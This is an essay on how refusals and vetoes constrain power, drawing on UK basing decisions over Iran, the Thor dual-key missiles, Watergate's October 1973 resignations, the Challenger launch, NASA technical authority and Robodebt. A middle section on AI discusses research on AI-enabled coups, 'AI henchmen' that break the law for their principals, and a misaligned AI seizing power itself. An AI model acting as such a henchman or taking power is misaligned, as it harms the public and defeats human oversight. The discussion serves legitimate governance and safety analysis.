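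In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused an American request to use RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for a pre-emptive attack on Iran, according to British press reports collected in *Britain blocking use of air bases Trump says would be needed* (Lendon, 2026). The reported reason was that a state that knowingly helps with an unlawful attack shares legal responsibility for it. The day after a phone call with Starmer, President Trump withdrew his support for Britain's plan to hand the islands that include Diego Garcia to Mauritius and lease back the base.

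On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran anyway. Starmer said that Britain had deliberately taken no part. His refusal kept the bases out of the first strikes, but the United States had other bases and aircraft. Bombers flying from North America take longer to reach Iran and can make fewer trips, so losing Fairford made the campaign less convenient but did not prevent it.

The next day, after Iran had fired missiles at countries across the region, Starmer agreed to a narrower request. In *PM statement on Iran* (2026), he said American forces could use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. Eighteen bombers arrived at Fairford over the next two weeks. On 20 March ministers extended the permission to cover strikes on Iranian sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

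Britain could grant or refuse access to its bases, but once it had agreed to a category of mission it had much less say over each flight. *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the flights, reports that an American operations centre chose the targets from American intelligence. Crews may have learned their targets only after take-off, as some bomber crews from Fairford did in the Iraq war of 2003. Drone Wars UK thinks it unlikely that a British officer could have vetoed a particular mission. The Ministry of Defence would not tell journalists whether it approved targets beforehand or checked them afterwards. In May a member of Parliament asked whether the defence secretary reviewed information about individual targets, but received only a general reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026).

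The limits may still have had some effect. Christoph Bergs of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, expected them to keep the number of flights modest, according to RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026). In April a newspaper reported that Britain would refuse any request to use the bases for attacks on bridges and power plants, which Trump had threatened. TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure* reported that the United States had made no such request at that point. American officials may have expected a refusal and not bothered to ask, or they may not have needed Fairford for those targets.

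Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy in July. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre en Iran* (2026) reports that the bombers left Fairford on 4 October, a week after police arrested men suspected of planning an attack on the base. The Pentagon did not say whether the bombers would return.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence that the United States will respect a British refusal, but this one was easy to respect because the attack could go ahead from elsewhere. They tell us little about what an American president would do in a nuclear crisis if he believed he had minutes to act and needed the aircraft in Britain. A backbench proposal in the UK Parliament, the *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill*, would require the government to give a parliamentary committee information about American operations from British bases. That would improve oversight of the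 bases, but the committee would have no power to stop a flight.

### Thor and its two keys

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 2,300 miles. From 1958 the United States sent 60 of them to eastern England, where the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated them until 1963. The American government had wanted its own servicemen to run the sites, but this was politically awkward for the British government, and RAF crews took over the missiles. The McMahon Act, an American law, kept the warheads under American control, as Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains. Each government therefore controlled something the other needed, and each had a key at the launch site:

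1. The two governments had to agree to launch, and each sent the order to its own officers.
2. An RAF officer used the British key to start the launch sequence. The crew rolled back the missile's shelter, raised the missile and pumped in its fuel and liquid oxygen, which took about fifteen minutes.
3. An American officer, acting on orders from his own command, used the second key to arm the warhead.
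4. The RAF crew completed the countdown and fired the engine.

The missile could not launch unless the British officer turned his key. If the American officer did not turn his, the RAF could still launch the missile, but its warhead would not explode. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike with Thor. The British could do so by doing nothing, without having to persuade anyone in Washington that a launch was wrong.

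Many missile sites require two officers to turn keys, but usually both officers serve the same government. That guards against one officer acting alone, but it doesn't let an ally block a launch it opposes. Thor's keys gave Britain a veto because the two officers answered to different governments. The veto covered only the 60 Thor missiles, so a British refusal would not have stopped other American missiles or any American bombers, including those based in Britain.

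The arrangement also depended on preventing either side from bypassing the other's key, just as separate shut-off systems in chemical plants depend on protection against bypassing. The American key-holder worked on an RAF station, surrounded by British servicemen, and anyone who could overpower him or rewire the controls might have got around his veto.

American officials worried about unauthorized use of the American warheads fitted to allied aircraft and missiles in other countries. In the early 1960s they began to install permissive action links, coded locks that keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The president's command system releases the codes, so soldiers who seize a weapon, or an American crew that decides to act alone, cannot simply use it. The locks help a president restrain the people who physically hold the weapons, but they don't help an ally or adviser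 restrain the president, who already has access to the codes.

### Cruise missiles without a British key

In 1983 the United States prepared to base cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft with nuclear warheads, at Greenham Common and later Molesworth in England. American crews would operate them, and Britain would have no key. Many people in Britain wanted one, so that the United States physically could not fire the missiles without British consent. Some of them opposed the missiles altogether, but others, including David Owen of the Social Democratic Party, accepted them.

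Thatcher's government replied that Britain already had an adequate safeguard, because the joint-decision understanding applied to the new missiles. Thatcher told Parliament that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. The government also objected to the cost. A minister pointed out in Hansard (1983) that Britain had owned and manned Thor, and had paid for nearly everything except the American force that guarded the warheads. The government argued that an equivalent arrangement for cruise missiles would mean buying them, and 160 were planned.

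Lord Kennet, who had asked the minister about the cost, wanted a British "finger on the safety catch", which was a smaller request than ownership. Engineers could presumably have designed a lock that needed a British code without transferring the missile to Britain, though the United States would have had to accept the lock on a weapon it owned and operated. The government's case was stronger on deterrence. An enemy might be less afraid of a missile that two governments had to agree to fire, since it could hope to frighten one of them into refusing. The same objection applied to Thor, and both governments had accepted it there.

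The critics' main complaint was that a promise depends on the goodwill of whoever makes it, at the moment when it is hardest to keep. In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean member of the Commonwealth whose head of state was the Queen, despite Thatcher's objections and with very little notice to London. Washington did not break the joint-decision understanding, because it did not use British bases. But the invasion gave the critics an example of how little a close ally's objection might count once a president had decided to act. The first cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common three weeks later, without a British key, and the last left in 1991 under a treaty with the Soviet Union.

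## The resignations of October 1973

The American president could not replace a British officer who refused to turn his key at a Thor site. President Richard Nixon could, however, replace the head of his own Justice Department, whose signature he needed on 20 October 1973 to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left office that evening rather than sign, and Solicitor General Robert Bork, who was next in line, signed the order.

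### Three orders in one evening

In May 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, as special prosecutor to investigate the 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and related allegations against Nixon and his staff. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox to be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties", and Richardson promised the Senate not to dismiss Cox without cause.

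Cox demanded tapes of conversations that Nixon had secretly recorded in his office. A federal appeals court upheld the demand on 12 October. Nixon offered instead to let a senator listen to the tapes and summarise them, but Cox rejected the offer on Friday 19 October.

On Saturday Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The White House said it had fired Ruckelshaus, but Nixon wrote to the next in line, Robert Bork, that Ruckelshaus had resigned. Bork was the Solicitor General, who normally argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court. He became acting Attorney General and signed a short letter discharging Cox "effective at once".

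Bork later explained to a House subcommittee why he dismissed Cox, in testimony reproduced by Shapiro (1976) in *Book Review*. He thought Nixon's decision was final, so a third refusal would not save Cox. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had given the Senate assurances about the investigation, but Bork had not. If he resigned without having made such a commitment, he expected the other senior officials to follow, leaving the department in chaos. He had considered dismissing Cox and then resigning, so that he would not appear to have done the President's bidding to save his job, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus both told him to stay on. Bork wrote in his memoirs that after the dismissal Nixon promised him the next vacant seat on the Supreme Court, but Nixon never had the chance to appoint him.

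Bork's main argument depended on a guess that Nixon would find somebody to sign. The guess was reasonable, because Nixon needed only one official. Suppose ten officials could have signed and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing. There would still have been a 65% chance that at least one of them would sign.

### What followed, and how long it took

| Date | Days after dismissal | Event |
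|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1973 | 0 | Bork dismisses Cox |
| 23 October | 3 | Bork abolishes the special prosecutor's office; Nixon agrees to surrender the tapes Cox had demanded |
| 30 October | 10 | The impeachment process begins in the House |
| 1 November | 12 | Bork appoints Leon Jaworski as special prosecutor |
| 14 November | 25 | A judge declares Cox's dismissal illegal |
| 24 July 1974 | 277 | The Supreme Court orders Nixon to surrender further tapes |
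| 9 August | 293 | Nixon resigns |

Nixon got the dismissal he had ordered on the first day, but the public reacted immediately. Western Union's Washington office received a record 71,000 telegrams about the dismissal in 36 hours, and members of the House quickly introduced at least 22 impeachment resolutions. A poll that week found 44% of Americans for impeachment and 43% against, a difference within the sampling error.

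Jaworski's terms were almost the same as Cox's, with one added protection: even for an extraordinary impropriety, Nixon could not have him dismissed without a consensus among certain congressional leaders. In *Nader v. Bork*, a suit that three members of Congress had pursued, the federal judge Gesell (1973) settled, for the time being, that Cox's dismissal had been illegal. He held that the regulation had the force of law and bound the department that had issued it. Bork's lawyers admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety, but argued that abolishing his office had lawfully removed him. Bork had restored the office within three weeks under nearly identical rules, and Gesell called the manoeuvre "simply a ruse".

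Gesell did not reinstate Cox. Cox had not joined the suit or asked to return, and Jaworski was already at work. The ruling helped Jaworski more, because the same wording now protected him. Gesell noted that someone might try to dismiss Jaworski too if he pressed too hard.

Jaworski subpoenaed more tapes. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Nixon and held that the regulation, while it remained in force, bound the executive. One of the tapes recorded Nixon approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation of the burglary. He released a transcript on 5 August, lost most of his remaining support in Congress and resigned four days later.

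It is hard to say how much of this the two resignations caused. Cox was fired the same evening, after defending his position at a televised press conference, and his firing might have caused an uproar even if Richardson had quietly signed the letter. An appeals court had also ruled against Nixon on the first tapes. The resignations probably made the order harder to defend, since two of Nixon's own appointees had given up their posts rather than carry it out. As a withdrawal of labour they failed within hours, but they did more by increasing the political damage to Nixon and helping to bring in Congress, which had power over him. The delay was tolerable because the tapes still existed and a new prosecutor could demand them.

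### Leaving, staying and speaking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice. For example, Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers most likely to demand better service had already switched. Loyalty can strengthen voice by keeping critics inside long enough to argue, particularly if the organisation's leaders know they might still leave.

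Hirschman also discussed American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. They told themselves they could prevent something worse, and this reason seemed stronger as the policy became more dangerous. Their superiors got used to their dissent and discounted it.

The events of 1973 only partly fit his account. A business notices exit because it loses revenue, but Nixon replaced the head of the Justice Department the same evening. By leaving, Richardson and Ruckelshaus also gave up their say in what the department did next. Their departure mattered because Congress and the public learned the reason for it, so exit worked as a form of voice.

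Hirschman's categories don't settle whether Bork was right to stay. Shapiro credits him with keeping the investigation running and appointing Jaworski. But he also signed the order abolishing the special prosecutor's office, and appointed Jaworski when Nixon was under heavy pressure to allow a new special prosecutor. A less cooperative acting Attorney General might have protected the investigation better, or Nixon might have found a more obedient one.

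Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), wanted more officials to resign in public protest. According to Time's review of the book, they thought quiet exits often helped turn misguided policies into national disasters. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticised the policy, under his own name, at any time from six months before leaving to two years after.

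According to Shapiro's account of Weisband and Franck's figures, only 8.7% of the American officials who resigned in the twentieth century did so in protest. Of those, 3% regained a post of equal or higher rank, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain, 53.8% of resigners went public, and 45.2% of them regained equal or higher rank, compared with 41.7% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck attributed this difference to the British system, in which ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament and can speak there. They proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the American Cabinet with members of Congress, who would keep their seats.

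These percentages may rest on few people. They would fit a group of 34 protesters in which one regained his rank (3%) and four returned to government at all (11.8%). Richardson and Ruckelshaus both did well later. Richardson became ambassador to Britain in 1975 and Secretary of Commerce in 1976, and Ruckelshaus returned in 1983 to run the Environmental Protection Agency, which he had led before.

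Shapiro objects that the figures cannot show why anyone left, or why some never came back, since people may resign in protest out of vanity or ambition, or quietly on principle. Richardson had spent the week before his resignation trying to get Cox to accept limits on his access to the tapes, and he refused Nixon's order on the narrow ground of his promise to the Senate. Shapiro also thinks the proposed amendment would backfire, since a president could win over members of Congress by offering them Cabinet posts.

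A larger gap in the evidence is that the figures do not measure how often a protest changed the policy. They measure how often officials protest and what it does to their careers, which helps explain why so few do it. Weisband and Franck thought a protest resignation benefited the political system even when it changed nothing, but an official, or a researcher at an AI company, who wants to stop a particular action needs to know the odds of stopping it.

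### If the subordinates were AI systems

Nixon at least had to find someone willing to sign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of dependence:

1. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. This spreads power through society.
2. AI systems that outperform human experts, together with robots that can replace soldiers, could do all of this work. Competition between companies and between armies would push leaders to use them.
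3. Human loyalty has to be earned and maintained, but developers could train AI systems to obey one person or a small group.
4. A leader with such a workforce could attempt a coup without persuading many people to join. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because the leader could replace the strikers.

The argument applies only to AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. Davidson and colleagues don't expect such systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there would be strong pressure to make them follow the law. They worry that a leader with legitimate authority could push for loyalty instead, especially in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

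The resignations of October 1973 are cited as an example of human reluctance checking power, but they are an awkward example because the refusals did not prevent Archibald Cox's dismissal. Reluctance is a much better safeguard when an order needs many people. Suppose each of ten officials independently has a 90% chance of refusing. If an order needs only one signature, there is a 65% chance that at least one official will sign. If a coup needs eight of the ten to take part, the chance that enough will agree is less than one in two million.

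Real people influence one another, so such odds exaggerate the protection. Davidson and colleagues mention that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Coups that small work because everyone else stays out of the way, often believing that the plotters have already won.

Suppose the ten officials were instead ten copies of one AI model, and that copies given the same order always made the same choice. If the model had a 10% chance of obeying, there would be a 10% chance that all ten obeyed. This would be safer than ten independent people for the single signature, but far more dangerous for the coup. A leader could also keep rewording the order until the model complied, which would reduce the safety advantage in the single-signature case.

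A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* objects that the leader of such a coup would have to trust AI, instead of people, to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it while it did so. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could then take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility, which makes the coup riskier for its leader but no safer for anyone else. The leader might also be unaware of the danger or discount it.

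### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help others break it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a legal proposal in which an AI agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it. A henchman might still obey most laws most of the time, because getting caught would hurt its principal.

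O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for a parallel. Current models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so the agents would not need every statute translated into code. The proposal concentrates on constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic rules about injuring others, and it does not require agents to obey every law perfectly.

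The case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from later lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want anyone who deploys such an agent to show beforehand that it follows the law.

An AI agent in Bork's place might not have refused to dismiss Cox. The regulation in force on 20 October plainly forbade dismissing him except for extraordinary impropriety. But Bork, a former law professor, later said he had believed the order was valid, and no court ruled otherwise until Judge Gesell did 25 days later. An agent would have had to reach Gesell's conclusion by itself, that evening, against the President's instructions. Nixon could also have made the question harder by having the regulation revoked before Cox was dismissed. Gesell thought that would have been illegal too, but his reasons were less obvious and partly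 depended on how quickly Bork restored the office.

The law also did not cover everything that mattered. Richardson refused because of his promise to the Senate, and Gesell found that such commitments had no legal effect. An agent that cared only about the law would have ignored the promise, and might have signed if the regulation had been a little weaker. Davidson and colleagues raise similar problems. A leader could give an agent false information, or use another AI to search for a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Some steps towards a coup, such as building hidden loyalties into the next generation of AI systems, may not be illegal.

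Critics have also asked why developers should use law as the standard when they could train AI directly on what people want. An agent bound to the letter of the law might withhold good advice because of a technicality, or try to get the law changed. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, replied that agents need to follow only some defined set of rules, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. This is a fair defence of law as a minimum. The May 2026 report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describes such agents only as "plausibly desirable".

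Even if an AI agent judged the law perfectly and refused an order, a president could have it retrained or switch to a model that would obey, perhaps as quickly as Nixon found Bork after Richardson refused. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large computing systems, in addition to the checks before deployment. These measures would make a replacement harder to find, provided that someone the president could not dismiss controlled them.

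## The Challenger launch: engineers without a veto

On the night of 27 January 1986, NASA also needed a signature to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the motors for the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, thought it would be too cold to launch. Their managers agreed, then reversed themselves after a private discussion of about half an hour, and one signed a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

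The fullest account of that night is in the report and hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

### Cold rubber and thin data

Thiokol built each motor in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. The primary ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. After about 0.17 seconds, the joint's movement made the backup less likely to work, so a slow primary ring might leave no seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, feared that cold would harden the rubber and make the ring seal more slowly.

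His main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. In one joint, hot gas had leaked past the primary ring and blackened the grease behind it around almost a third of the circumference. For Challenger, forecasters expected a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

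Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and his colleagues replied that the second-worst leak had happened on a flight at 75°F, and that a motor test-fired on the ground at 36°F had not leaked. Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project for Thiokol and was at the launch site in Florida, objected that workers had filled holes in the joint putty by hand before the ground tests. Boisjoly said the leak on the cold flight had been much worse than the one at 75°F. But when NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

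The flight records contained better evidence that cold was linked to O-ring damage than anyone presented that night. The discussion had compared only flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would be less than 1 in 250.

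### Half an hour off the line

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, confirmed in testimony to the commission that Hardy told this to everyone on the line. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto as long as it kept saying no, but its engineers did not, because its managers spoke for the company.

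Joseph Kilminster, the vice president in charge of Thiokol's booster work, at first said he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. According to his testimony, the existing rules set a minimum of 31°F for the air but none for the joints. With a 53°F minimum, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April. According to McDonald's notes for the commission, another NASA manager guessed that Thursday morning, two days later, would be warm enough.

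Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer with his colleagues in Utah. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over their evidence again until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend a launch. Mason later said they had taken comfort from tests in which an O-ring sealed even after engineers had cut large pieces out of it.

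Around 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. When Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, McDonald told Mulloy that he would not sign it and that the signed copy would have to come from Utah. Kilminster signed it and faxed it to Florida before midnight.

In an interview quoted in his LAist obituary, McDonald later described signing as his job. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. On either account, McDonald's refusal did not delay the launch, because his supervisor was available to sign.

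McDonald had already suggested waiting until the afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F. He now argued for canceling the morning launch because of the seals, ice on the launch pad, and a storm that was keeping the booster recovery ships out of position. NASA's managers told him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on as advice.

### Who heard the objection

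| Official | Position | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | The whole dispute on the line |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain of launch decisions | That some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, and that it was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
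| Jesse Moore | NASA's head of space flight, above Aldrich | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They warned him that the recovery ships would be too far away to save the boosters' parachutes and some other parts, worth about $1 million, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy later explained that he considered the seals a booster problem, which his own level of management had settled. Reinartz's deputy had recommended telling Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it.

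Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that the others would have either. These officials had strong reason to say so after seven deaths, but the people who controlled the launch never had to consider the engineers' objection.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that this had always been his experience with Marshall, but that on 27 January "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

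This mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. That was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, but a reason to go ahead if it had to show that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's final recommendation called the temperature data inconclusive and still supported launching.

No engineer could have met the reversed standard. Suppose cold seals gave the launch a one-in-ten chance of killing the crew. An engineer would be right to stop the launch but could not prove that it would fail, because it probably wouldn't. Even on Challenger, as the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, five of the joints had held, so anyone who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

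The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Its engineers did not know where the ice on the launch pad would go when the engines fired, and its representative told Aldrich that Rockwell could not assure him it was safe to fly. Aldrich understood this as a small extra risk that nobody could measure, and he went ahead because Rockwell had not asked him to stop. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident. But Aldrich heard this warning and still went ahead, so hearing about the O-rings might not have changed his decision.

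### Pressure or routine

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. McDonald testified that he had been at Marshall the week before to negotiate another contract.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had followed the accepted practice of their workplace, which had become dangerous. In her view they had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Each time a shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to tolerate it and flew again. By 1986 they expected this departure from the design. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On the night of the teleconference the participants also applied their usual standard for technical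 arguments, giving numbers more weight than an engineer's impression of blackened grease. Schedule pressure mattered in Vaughan's account mainly because people had long accepted it as part of the job.

Much of the commission's evidence fits her explanation. Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-ring problem, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. His office did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with launches in normal weather, despite the flaw. Hardy remembered the teleconference as much like other preflight discussions.

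Routine explains the years of waivers better than it explains the half hour in Utah, when Thiokol's managers dropped a recommendation they had just made. They did so with little new evidence, after their customer objected. The evening was not routine for Lund, at least, who said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If customer pressure was the main problem, engineers need protection from it and a direct line to the launch director. If routine was the main problem, a direct line is not enough, because engineers who have come to accept a flaw may not think to use it. Someone outside the project then has to set the limits and decide when to waive them.

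### The officer with a destruct switch

Major Gerald Bieringer of the US Air Force did have an off-switch that day. He was the range safety officer, responsible for protecting people and property from stray rockets. After Challenger broke up, both boosters flew out of the fireball still burning. Bieringer saw one flying steadily across his video screen and thought it might endanger land or shipping. In a statement reproduced by the commission, he wrote that he recommended to the senior range safety officer that they destroy the boosters, sent a command to arm the explosive charges, waited about ten seconds and sent the command to fire. That was about 110 seconds after launch. He did not need the launch managers' consent, and Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that a controller in Houston told the flight director about the signal after it was sent.

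Bieringer was independent partly because he worked for the Air Force, which ran range safety for every launch from the area and did not answer to NASA's shuttle managers for their schedule. The Air Force also had its own explosive charges on the boosters and the fuel tank, which it could set off with coded radio commands from the ground. Bieringer's displays tracked where the vehicle would land. Engineers had set the limits beforehand, as they do for a chemical plant's separate shut-off system.

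The separation was incomplete, because NASA had agreed the criteria for destroying a shuttle, and its flight director in Houston would judge whether a shuttle that crossed its limits was still under control. The range safety rules also relied on studies at Marshall, which had predicted that boosters separated early would tumble, but Challenger's flew straight. Bieringer's tracking displays gave him no useful information just after the break-up, and without live television he would not have sent the destruct commands. He had his own switch, but he could still have failed to use it because he depended on someone else's prediction.

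Bieringer's job was also much narrower than the Thiokol engineers'. He protected people on the ground, and the charges would have killed any crew still aboard. By the time he fired them, nobody wanted to save the boosters, so the episode doesn't show whether a range safety officer would have overruled Houston in a real disagreement.

### An independent technical authority

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch, and managers had not obtained the pictures of the wing that engineers wanted. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues studied the accident and found that NASA's culture and team dynamics made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news.

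That year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would control the technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own restriction six times.

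NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. It later divided the authority among engineering, safety and health officials, many of them at its regional centres, and paid them from outside the budgets of the projects they check. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which goes up through management, if necessary to the NASA administrator. A project manager may proceed in the meantime, but has to inform the level above. The administrator, who is responsible for both safety and the schedule, makes the final decision.

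In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam still posed a danger. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch. Both officials accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. NASA had fixed the communication failure that kept Thiokol's objection from Aldrich and Moore, but its technical experts still could not veto the administrator's decision.

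The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, reviewed the arrangement in its 2025 annual report. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wanted technical authority to have assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel worried that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight of its commercial partners. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. A formally independent authority can still depend on a contractor's analysis if it has too few engineers to do its own.

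NASA raised similar concerns after investigating Starliner, a Boeing capsule whose thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Its report, released in February 2026, found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", Scientific American reports. Roberto sees many of the same problems that he and his colleagues found after Columbia. But in August 2024, while the capsule was still docked at the station, NASA refused to accept inconclusive evidence as a reason to proceed. It brought Starliner back empty, although Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely.

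## Robodebt: rulings that did not stop an automated system

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who could only advise their managers, an Australian tribunal could make binding orders about welfare debts. It ruled repeatedly against Robodebt, an automated system for collecting those debts, but the government kept the system running for about three more years. The government could do this while obeying every order, because each order covered a single debt.

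The system, widely known as Robodebt, operated from July 2015 to November 2019. It applied fixed rules and simple arithmetic, and involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services ran it and could stop it without technical difficulty, as it did for a time in 2017. The case is useful here because the difficulty lay in getting the people who controlled the off-switch to use it.

### How averaging produced debts

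In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings as they go. The tax office also has figures from employers, but for a year or a whole period of employment. The federal judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how Robodebt compared the two:

1. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
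2. If the result differed from what the person had reported, the system sent a letter asking them to confirm or update their income.
3. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system treated the average as their actual earnings.
4. It recalculated their benefit on that basis and demanded any supposed overpayment. The department could take the money from a tax refund or a bank account.

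In an invented example, a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $100. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights, which she reports correctly, and she receives $500 each time. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000.

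- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed entitlement while unemployed: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: ($500 − $50) × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing. A neighbour who claimed for the same 13 fortnights but secretly earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year would have the same tax record and owe the full $5,850. The annual figure therefore gives the department a reason to ask questions, but does not show whether a person owes a debt.

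People could correct the figures by sending payslips or bank statements, but Murphy notes that many had great difficulty finding these for jobs from years before. They had to prove that they owed nothing, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch would be unsafe.

### Who could object, and to how much

| Who objected | What they could do | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers, 2014 | Advise | The whole scheme, but binding on nobody |
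| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, from 2016 | Replace the department's decision with its own | The one debt under review |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Investigate, publish and recommend | The whole system, but binding on nobody |
| Federal Court, 2019 | Declare a debt invalid | One debt, though the reasoning could apply to others |

Until 2019, the tribunal could give orders but dealt with only one debt at a time, while those who could consider the whole system had no power to give orders.

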